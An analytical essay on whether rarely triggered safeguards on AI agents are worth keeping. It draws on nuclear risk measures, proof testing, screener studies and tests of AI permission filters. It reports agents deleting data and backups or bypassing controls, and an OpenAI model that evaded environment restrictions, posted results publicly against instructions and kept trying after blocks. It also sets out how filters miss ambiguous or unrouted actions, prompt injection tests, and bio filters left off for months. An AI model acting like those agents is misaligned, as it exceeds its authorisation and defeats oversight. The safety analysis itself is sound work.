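In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The real chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals.

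The manager's best argument is probably that the agents' accounts have no access to the backups. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has set the permissions wrongly, and that the check would then stop one deletion every 20 years. The expected rate is one deletion stopped every 2,000 years, just enough to justify keeping the check. An audit of the permissions could show within weeks whether the check is worth keeping, which the company could not learn from centuries of logs. If the audit reduced the 1% to 0.1%, the expected rate would fall to one every 20,000 years and the company should drop the check.

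### Safeguards with other layers behind them

The catch rate in the break-even rule should include only the deletions that nothing else would have stopped. Nuclear engineers have formal measures for this. They start with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant would have a serious accident. They then calculate how that estimate would change if one part always failed or never failed.

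Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined one such measure, Risk Achievement Worth (RAW), to show which parts most need to stay reliable. Engineers usually pair it with Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V). If R₀ is the present risk, R₊ the risk if the part always fails, and R₋ the risk if it never fails, then

RAW = R₊ / R₀

F-V = (R₀ − R₋) / R₀

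A part's risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which the risk would rise without it. Its Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of the present risk that would disappear if the part were perfect. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) makes a part a candidate for the "safety-significant" class if its F-V is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2. If a single cause could disable several parts together, the RAW threshold for that joint failure is 20.

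Suppose the company's agents attempt the deletion once in ten years. The account permissions and the check each fail one time in 1,000, and either alone can stop the deletion. Other causes, such as fire or extortion by hackers, would destroy the data and backups once in 250 years. In the table's last column, half of each layer's failures come from the same fault, such as a bad update to software that both layers use.

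| | Independent layers | Layers with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Losses caused by agents | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 20,000 years |
| RAW of the check | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| F-V of the check | 0.00003 | 0.012 |
| RAW of both layers failing together | 26 | 26 |
| Yearly worth of the check | $1 million | $0.5 million |

With independent layers, the check prevents about $1 million of expected losses a year and costs $4 million, so the company should drop it. But by the same calculation, the permissions also prevent only about $1 million a year. If one manager used this reasoning to drop the check and another used it to drop the permissions, expected losses would rise by $1 billion a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the US nuclear regulator, warned that a group of parts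 can matter even if none of them matters individually. After removing one layer, the company has to recalculate the worth of the other.

The shared fault makes losses caused by agents 500 times as frequent and raises the check's F-V above the threshold, but it halves the check's value, because the check now fails in half the cases where the permissions do. In a similar example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a valve has a RAW of 1.7 on its own, while the event in which a common cause stops it and two others from opening has a RAW of 54. In both examples, the group of safeguards that can fail together deserves close attention, and removing the shared fault may do more good than adding another layer with the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI systems safe. If all seven failed under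 the same conditions, using them together would provide no more protection than using one.

A low RAW can also mean that a safeguard works badly. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that a part's RAW cannot exceed one divided by its probability of failure. A check that fails half the time therefore cannot have a RAW above 2, however much depends on it. The paper also compares two ways of halving the risk in a system whose only safeguard fails one time in ten. Making that safeguard twice as reliable raises its RAW from 10 to 20, because everything now depends on it staying that reliable. Adding a second safeguard that fails half the time reduces the risk equally but leaves the first safeguard's RAW at 10, so even an unreliable second safeguard can be useful if it fails for different reasons.

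Both measures are ratios, so they are unsuitable for setting a budget. If fire and hackers destroyed the data only once in 25,000 years, the check's RAW with independent layers would rise from 1.02 to about 3.5, but the check would still save only $1 million a year. To decide whether to pay for a safeguard, the company should multiply R₊ − R₀ by the loss.

### How American reactors use the measures

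Regulators wrote the original American list of "safety-related" reactor equipment before there was much operating experience. Later risk assessments found that some listed equipment mattered little for safety and some unlisted equipment mattered a good deal. Since 2004, a voluntary federal rule, 10 CFR 50.69 (*Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*), has let plants correct for this. It sorts equipment into four classes, according to whether it is on the original list and whether it is significant for safety. Listed equipment of low significance no longer has to meet many of the special requirements for testing, quality assurance and reporting.

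Equipment needs more than a low RAW and a low F-V to be put in that class. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, analysts also assume that the part and any identical low-rated parts in the same system have failed, then check what else would prevent damage to the reactor core. They require more backups the more often that protection would be needed. A panel of plant experts then reviews the result but cannot overrule a high rating from the main risk model or the check on backups. Finally, analysts raise the assumed failure rates of all the low-rated parts at once, typically by a factor of three to five, and confirm that the plant's total risk stays within limits. This step guards against the two managers' mistake.

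The regulation requires a plant to record its reasons before it drops any requirements, and to keep inspecting and testing the listed equipment. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds that plants may not remove this equipment or let it stop working. The rule therefore makes rarely used safeguards cheaper to keep, but plants needed a separate decision before they could remove their hydrogen recombiners. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an NRC proposal that Power Magazine dates to July 1, 2026, would give risk calculations a larger role by letting plants use them to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk.

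An AI company can copy the procedure more easily than the numbers. The advisory committee called the choice of measures somewhat arbitrary and said nobody knew how the thresholds related to the frequency of core damage. It also warned that gaps in the risk model distort the results. Nuclear plants at least have detailed models and thousands of reactor-years of data, while the failure rates in the company's example are invented.

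### Whether the company could restore it in time

The break-even rule treats removal as permanent. If a company could restore a safeguard after the first sign of trouble, removing it would be less risky, since the company would suffer only the losses that occurred before it reacted.

Suppose a harmless warning, such as a failed attempt, would precede a fraction w of dangerous deletions early enough for the company to restore the check. Removing the check then exposes the company only to the remaining deletions, with an expected loss of (1 − w) × $98 million a year. That loss is less than the check's $4 million cost only if w is above 96%. For the refund signature, a warning is almost guaranteed, because the first bad refund would alert the company at little cost.

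*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dangerous AI actions that leave people time to intervene from those that may do harm before anyone can respond. With new technology, it can be hard to tell in advance which kind an action will be. Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that checklists for familiar risks come from trial and error, which is not available for novel risks.

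Warnings help only if someone is looking for them, and if the check was the only thing recording attempted deletions, removing it would also remove the warning. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline addresses this problem by calling for an assessment of whether a plant's monitoring could detect a decline of the size the analysts assumed. This works for valves, which tend to wear out gradually and one at a time, but a new model can change every agent's behaviour overnight.

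Restoring a safeguard also takes time. An engineer can re-enable a software check in minutes if the company has maintained the code, but hiring and training a team of reviewers may take months.

These considerations often favour delaying the decision. If a test of the check will be ready in three months, keeping the check until then costs $1 million, while going without it would cost an expected $24 million or so by the engineers' estimate. But the delay should have an end date. A disaster may reveal that removing the check was a mistake, but a company that wrongly keeps it for twenty years spends $80 million and may never find out.

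### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

If the loss is large enough, the break-even rule favours any safeguard with a catch rate above zero. A supporter of the check could claim that losing the data might bankrupt the company, start a financial crisis and end in a war. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to outweigh the money. Price believes that greater possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, but he accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection.

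Kent's paper shows how demanding the reasoning can become. Under British policy on radioactive waste, a risk of killing about five people was unacceptable if it exceeded one in a million a year. Kent scaled this to the whole population and concluded that a risk of human extinction should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting a billion years of future generations lowered the limit to 10⁻²². By the rule of three, confirming even the 10⁻¹⁵ limit from experience would take 3 × 10¹⁵ years without a catastrophe, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. A theoretical argument could hardly confirm it either, because the argument itself might be flawed. If the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion to meet the same limit.

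Kent anticipated the complaint that such standards are "Utopian". He replied that more research could have tightened RHIC's limits considerably, and that a policy nobody could apply consistently would need rethinking. He also accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a non-negligible risk, if its supporters argued this openly. This concession is substantial because it replaces a fixed threshold with a comparison of risks and benefits.

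One way to resist the mugger is to demand a credible mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone assessing the risk from an autonomous AI system to explain how its permitted actions could cause the harm, why it might take them, and why the safeguards might fail. The backup-deletion check meets this standard because agents have already deleted live data and backups at smaller companies. The story about war adds several steps, each of which might not happen. A loss a thousand times larger makes a stronger case for the check than the smaller loss does only if it is more than a thousandth as likely.

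Price also argues that the objection is not relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that experts give are far from tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, supports him. For each of 24 risks, the experts gave at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These are judgements, not measured frequencies, but they are too high to be Pascalian. They are little help in judging a particular safeguard, though, because a 5% chance of catastrophe does not justify a check that would be unlikely to prevent it.

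A more general answer is to compare a safeguard with other uses of the same money. Suppose that one safeguard costs $4 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe once in 10,000 years, while another costs $1 million a year and would prevent the same catastrophe once in 5,000 years. The second prevents eight times as much loss per dollar. Making the loss larger increases the value of both safeguards by the same proportion, so an enormous loss cannot be a reason to choose the first. With a limited budget, paying the mugger has to be compared with funding every other safeguard against an equally enormous loss.

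Other spending can also reduce the loss itself. If an offline copy of the data would cut the company's loss from $10 billion to $500 million, the check would be worth only $4.9 million a year, barely more than it costs.

This differs from the argument, which Kent rejects, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than natural risks such as asteroid impacts. An existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, but the next million dollars may be better spent on reducing the existing danger.

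Industries set nonzero limits on the risk of terrible events. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists many of them, including one core damage accident per 10,000 years for American reactors. Zamalloa-Chion uses the list to argue that people tolerate far too much risk of extinction from AI, but the list also shows that engineers can take disasters seriously without spending unlimited amounts to prevent them.

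### Failures nobody has thought of

All of these calculations leave out dangers nobody has identified. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue that a risk model cannot include a probability for such dangers, because it can only include events its builders know about. They conclude that quantitative risk assessments are always too optimistic.

Wortman and Kee's example comes from the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant where an electrical fault shut down a reactor in December 1995. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped about six steps (of less than half an inch each) from the bottom. The rods had passed a test after the plant's last refuelling, but it timed only their free fall, up to the point where they began to brake. Investigators found that radiation had made fuel assemblies of a new design prone to buckling,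 a problem nobody had expected in that type of reactor. The reactor stayed safely shut down because its designers had given the rods more capacity than they needed. Wortman and Kee warn that people may discover other failures of this kind only by investigating a catastrophe.

This is a good reason to keep some protection beyond what a calculation supports, but it cannot justify every safeguard, since it applies equally to any safeguard someone might propose. Price points out that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Anyone who removes the check implicitly assumes that it would catch less than one deletion in 2,500 years.

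Some safeguards protect against unforeseen causes better than others. The spare capacity at South Texas helped even though nobody had predicted the buckling, because it did not depend on why the rods stopped short. The backup-deletion check likewise blocks a command whether the agent issued it because of a misunderstanding, a malicious document or something nobody has imagined. This gives it an advantage over a filter that detects only known malicious instructions. But the check does not protect against deletions by an unforeseen route, as PocketOS found when its agent bypassed the hosting company's dashboard.

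## How can one know that it would work when needed?

The calculations so far mostly assume that the check would stop a deletion if an agent attempted one. The company can't confirm this from the log, but it doesn't have to wait for a real attempt to find out. It can run a planted test, which presents the safeguard with an artificial demand to see whether it acts. Industrial plants have relied on such tests for decades, and airports use them on X-ray screeners.

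### Hidden failures and proof tests

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has a category called low-demand mode for safeguards that are needed no more than once a year. A typical example is a valve that cuts off the fuel when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. If the valve rusts in the open position, nobody notices, because the valve is normally open. Engineers call this a hidden failure. It stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the pressure gets too high and the valve doesn't close.

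A proof test is a scheduled test for hidden failures, so that technicians can repair them. Suppose these failures arrive at a constant rate λ and each test finds all of them. At a time t after a test, the chance that the safeguard has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when it is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero after one test to λτ just before the next, where τ is the interval between tests. Since a demand can come at any moment, what matters is the average:

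average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

If the valve has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 demands. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average is 0.043, or one in 23, and the chance that it has failed by the end of the tenth year is 8.4%. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λτ, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. The shortcut, λτ/2, gives 0.044 for the ten-year case.

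Real tests also miss some failures. If the yearly test finds only 90% of them and the rest remain undetected for the full ten years, the average probability that the safeguard fails when needed nearly doubles, from 0.0044 to 0.0083.

An update to another system can disconnect the company's check. Suppose this happens once in five years on average. After two years without a test, there is a 33% chance that the check no longer works. If agents attempt the deletion once a century, the expected loss without a check is $100 million a year, so the expected loss from a possibly broken check is then $33 million a year. A script that tries to delete a decoy backup every night would reveal the fault within a day and reduce that expected loss to an average of about $27,000 a year.

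However, the test has to resemble the real task. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checked its airport scanners. The TSA certified each type of machine before installing it, and screeners regularly calibrated the machines to show that they were minimally operational. Neither step showed whether an installed machine still met the detection requirements. When the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of explosives detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in 2015 and 2016, some did not. The TSA has since adopted reviews every two to three years, but it cannot use live explosives or simulants in them, so it measures things like image quality instead. In February 2026, GAO was still waiting for test results before it would consider the work complete.

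The nightly decoy has a similar weakness. It shows that the check is connected, but not that it would recognise a deletion written in another way. To measure that, the company needs to test many different commands, because repeating one command shows little more than sending it once. By the rule of three, if the check caught all of 300 varied deletion commands, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for commands of that kind would be 1%.

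### People who look for rare things

Human reviewers also have hidden failures. One is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

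Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how often mammography specialists missed the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The effect seems to grow as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

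Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses come from a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly, but *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of them to drifting attention. The misses are also hard to prevent. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it raised false alarms.

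Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar benefit by scattering planted targets through the task in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts to 250 ordinary ones improved detection of the unplanted Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms.

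In a second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. They may have improved by changing where they looked first. In a third experiment, where four-fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, eye tracking showed that participants looked earlier at shapes resembling that kind but did not inspect more of the display. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76%. An owner who keeps planting the same kind of test may therefore train reviewers to find that kind of test without making them better at finding other problems.

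Airports have used planted targets for years, a practice called threat image projection. The software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial, and it records every hit and miss. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

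Separating stronger from weaker screeners with modest reliability took about 100 images per screener, provided the images were hard enough. Psychologists recommend high reliability before a score affects someone's job, and reaching that level took between 357 and 728 images per screener in half a year, depending on the period. No screener saw that many in the last half-year.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, less than their scores on planted images would suggest. An earlier study at an international airport had found that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic, which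 probably made some of them too easy to spot. Scores on planted images also rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to know the images. Planted images are good for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch.

The benefit of planted cases is less clear in breast screening, where *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

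### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers applied the same idea to people who approve an AI agent's commands. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The study changed only the text of one permission request in each session, so the dangerous command never ran.

Overall, the testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the filter blocked 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the filter stopped, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

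| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. The testers and the filter therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because the ones that got past the filter also looked less alarming to people. With a filter this good, the hypothetical company would still expect to lose about $11 million a year from missed deletions. Adding reviewers like the testers behind the filter would prevent only about $0.6 million of that loss. Without the filter, the same reviewers would prevent nearly $14 million a year.

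An 86% miss rate is far worse than the 30% in the baggage experiment, probably in part because Wolfe's volunteers knew they were searching for something, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and hadn't been told to expect a dangerous command. The testers' refusal rate also fell to about 5% after fifty requests, while the filter's stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the fall, but it could also occur if testers who approve everything work faster, because more of them would then have answered fifty requests before the planted one appears.

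The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and real users of Anthropic's coding agent do pay attention in some situations. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But every session in the study contained a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in ordinary work, where the low-prevalence effect would make people miss more of them.

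Anthropic, which used the study to support making its own filter the default, also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. This comparison avoids the study's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The study shows that routine approval by inattentive people is a weak safeguard, but it does not show that people are unable to review actions well.

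### Why tests of the same filter disagree

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the filter missed 17% of 52 real cases and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Both rates come from offline tests on stored examples.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true miss rates that are compatible with the result. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

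(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30%. For the synthetic cases it is narrower, 4.4% to 7.3%, but those are invented examples of only one kind of harm. The first interval also doesn't account for any bias in how Anthropic found the 52 cases. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a filter to catch.

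A miss rate also depends on how many false alarms the owner will accept. The filter's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For a general filter on ten million commands a year, an 8.5% false alarm rate would mean 850,000 interruptions. But if only 1,000 of those commands touched the backups, a check on backups alone could be just as strict and cause only 85 interruptions a year.

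An independent test produced a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's general wish was clear but its limits were not. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Fixed rules determined in advance which jobs the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter stopped 27 of those 142 and missed the other 115, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%).

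The filter missed some actions because it does not check edits to files inside the user's project. This is by design, since users can normally review and undo those edits. In the experiment, however, some project files held records of live jobs and stored data, and the agent sometimes edited them directly when it could not find the usual tool. These edits accounted for 51 of the misses. Among the actions the filter did check, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70%) and wrongly blocked 32% of the safe ones.

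| Test of the filter | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases from staff | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that reached the filter | 91 | 70% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Most of the spread probably reflects how obvious the danger was. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The tests still suggest the same weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it, a mistake that is easiest to make when requests are ambiguous. The 81% also includes actions that the filter never saw, so it is the better figure for a user who wants to know how much protection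 the whole system gives, while the 70% is better for an engineer trying to improve the filter.

Ji and colleagues say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's and should not be applied to ordinary use. They tested one model on four kinds of artificial task, and one of these, clearing out old stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would be 64%. Anthropic has also changed the filter since then.

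A filter therefore has no single probability of failure on demand, because the figure depends on the mix of dangerous commands it faces. If nine in ten were as plain as Anthropic's planted ones and the tenth was as ambiguous as those in the independent test, the filter would miss about 17%. With an even split, it would miss about 41%. Nobody knows the right mix for a deletion that no agent at the company has attempted.

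The company may be able to answer the manager without knowing whether the check would work when needed. If agents attempt the deletion once a century, the check is worth its $4 million a year unless it misses more than 96% of attempts. Even if it missed 81%, it would prevent $19 million of expected losses a year. Reducing the miss rate from 81% to 17% would be worth another $64 million a year, so a bad test result is usually a better reason to repair a check than to remove it.

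### Replaying past incidents

A safeguard's owner can make tests more realistic by basing them on real incidents. The simplest way is to feed the commands recorded in an incident to a new version of the safeguard and count how many it would have stopped. This works for a filter that judges one command at a time, but some dangers become visible only over a long series of steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it got around restrictions on its environment in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. It once published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can halt it. OpenAI then recreated a small set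 of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran it with the new safeguards on.

The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity, though it gave no counts. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It timed out before it ran and did little harm, but the monitor had still missed a potentially serious action, and the next such command might not time out.

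Unlike replaying a stored command, rerunning a situation may not lead the model to attempt the same thing again, as OpenAI notes, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a rerun doesn't trigger the safeguard, the reason may be that the model did nothing the safeguard should have stopped. Someone has to read what the model did before counting that run as a success or a miss.

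Replay covers only incidents that someone noticed, and engineers will often have designed the safeguard with those incidents in mind. A fairer test includes cases the engineers haven't seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's filter this way, using synthetic attacks. It shared one set with Anthropic, which improved the filter, and then ran a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In the second set, the improved filter caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had received.

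### Testing against attackers

If people are trying to defeat the safeguard, its average miss rate over a fixed list of tests is a poor guide to how often it will fail, because attackers will look for the cases it misses. Companies therefore use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they find.

Testing safeguards by trying to break them used to depend on scarce experts. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Across eight bounty questions and three generations of filter, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks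 to months.

This makes it practical to repeat a demanding test after every change to a safeguard, as a plant repeats its proof tests. It also makes a bounty with few successful entries weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, since a better search of the same filters found more ways past them. Both methods find the worst weakness that a given amount of effort can uncover, but a real attacker may put in more effort. Neither method gives a probability of failure on demand.

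An attack test can also give a clean result for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack agents running with Anthropic's filter by placing malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of the 720 attempts on each of three models succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate for each model. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and counting scenarios instead raises the limit to 4%. More importantly, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with the permission checks switched off, which is less than one in 720. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the test hardly measured what the filter added. To measure that, a tester has to put the dangerous command directly in front of the filter, as the August study did.

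### What planted tests leave out

Planted tests don't show how often real demands come, and they reveal little about kinds of demand that nobody thought to plant. The control rods at South Texas passed a test that timed only their free fall, and then stopped short of the bottom. A tester who sent Anthropic's filter only typed commands would never have discovered that edits to project files bypass it. Testers tend to choose dangers that the designers also thought of, so measured miss rates are more likely to be too low than too high, unless the tester has deliberately looked for hard cases.

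The most dangerous step is often impossible to test directly. Just as the TSA cannot put live explosives through its scanners, the company cannot order an agent to delete its real backups as a test. It can instead use two partial tests, which together cover more than either would alone. The first is to run the whole sequence on a copy of its systems, where failure is harmless but the permissions and connections may differ from the real ones. The second is to place a decoy backup on the live system, where the connections are right but the check might treat the decoy differently from a backup that matters.

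Frequent tests can also change how people respond to real demands. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who encounters threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing there. For this reason, they recommend keeping covert tests with real objects. Similarly, an engineer who has received fifty drill alerts from the backup-deletion check might mistake the first real one for another drill.

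Finally, most tests end when the safeguard acts, but a real incident may continue. OpenAI's model kept looking for other ways to proceed after a block, whereas earlier models gave up. If a filter misses 11% of dangerous commands and an agent makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 69%, assuming the attempts are independent. Anthropic's filter hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row, which would reduce the chance to about 30%. Similar commands tend to get similar verdicts, so the true figures are probably lower, but a test that sends one command and stops at the first block cannot measure them. The company should let some of its planted tests continue after the block to see what the agent tries next and whether anyone responds to the alert.

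## Could the safeguard be switched off without anyone knowing?

Planted tests check a safeguard only on the routes where someone sends them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for about 50,000 people for eleven months without the company noticing.

### Eleven months without filters

The filters are classifiers, programs that read conversations with a model and block it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, until April 2026. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during the gap, and the vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations.

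Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic concluded that such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer.

The blocking was off because traffic from the platforms carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag also turned off logging, so reviewers would not have seen any dangerous requests from contractors. To find any such requests later, someone had to go back to the raw transcripts.

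Anthropic eventually did this with another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, which read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

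Anthropic still raised a risk rating from its February 2026 report, which had called the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. The company now says the risk in February was "low". Raising the rating without evidence of harm makes sense, because the risk depended on what the contractors could have done while the filters were off. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

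The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry. He points to another disclosure in the same report, about filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of the models' training data. The filters were misconfigured and removed none of those transcripts for several generations of models before anyone noticed. He adds that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had no classifiers.

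### What the gap shows about need

Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges without the filters during the gap and found no harm, but that does not show that the filters can safely be dropped. By the rule of three, if none of those exchanges was a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such attempts is about 2 in 100 million, which still allows about three a year at the same volume of traffic. The exchanges were also not independent, because each contractor produced an average of about 2,700. Counting people instead gives an upper limit of 3 in 50,000, which would allow 6,000 people making such attempts on a service with 100 million users.

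Contractors are also a poor sample of the people the filters are meant to stop. Someone looking for help with a weapon would find it easier to open an ordinary account than to get a job with a vendor. The contractors had little reason to suspect that the filters were off, so anyone with bad intentions might not have tried.

Some contractors did misuse their access in other ways. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and had used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters.

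Dangerous requests occur elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the American radio station WDBO (2026), these cases include attempts to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

The scan may also have missed attempts. If it would have caught only half of them, the limit doubles to about 4.5 in 100 million. An attempt could easily go unnoticed in the red-teaming transcripts, because red-teamers ask for dangerous things as part of their job. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no clear misuse, but at the usual 95% level that result is consistent with clear misuse in up to 34 of the 378.

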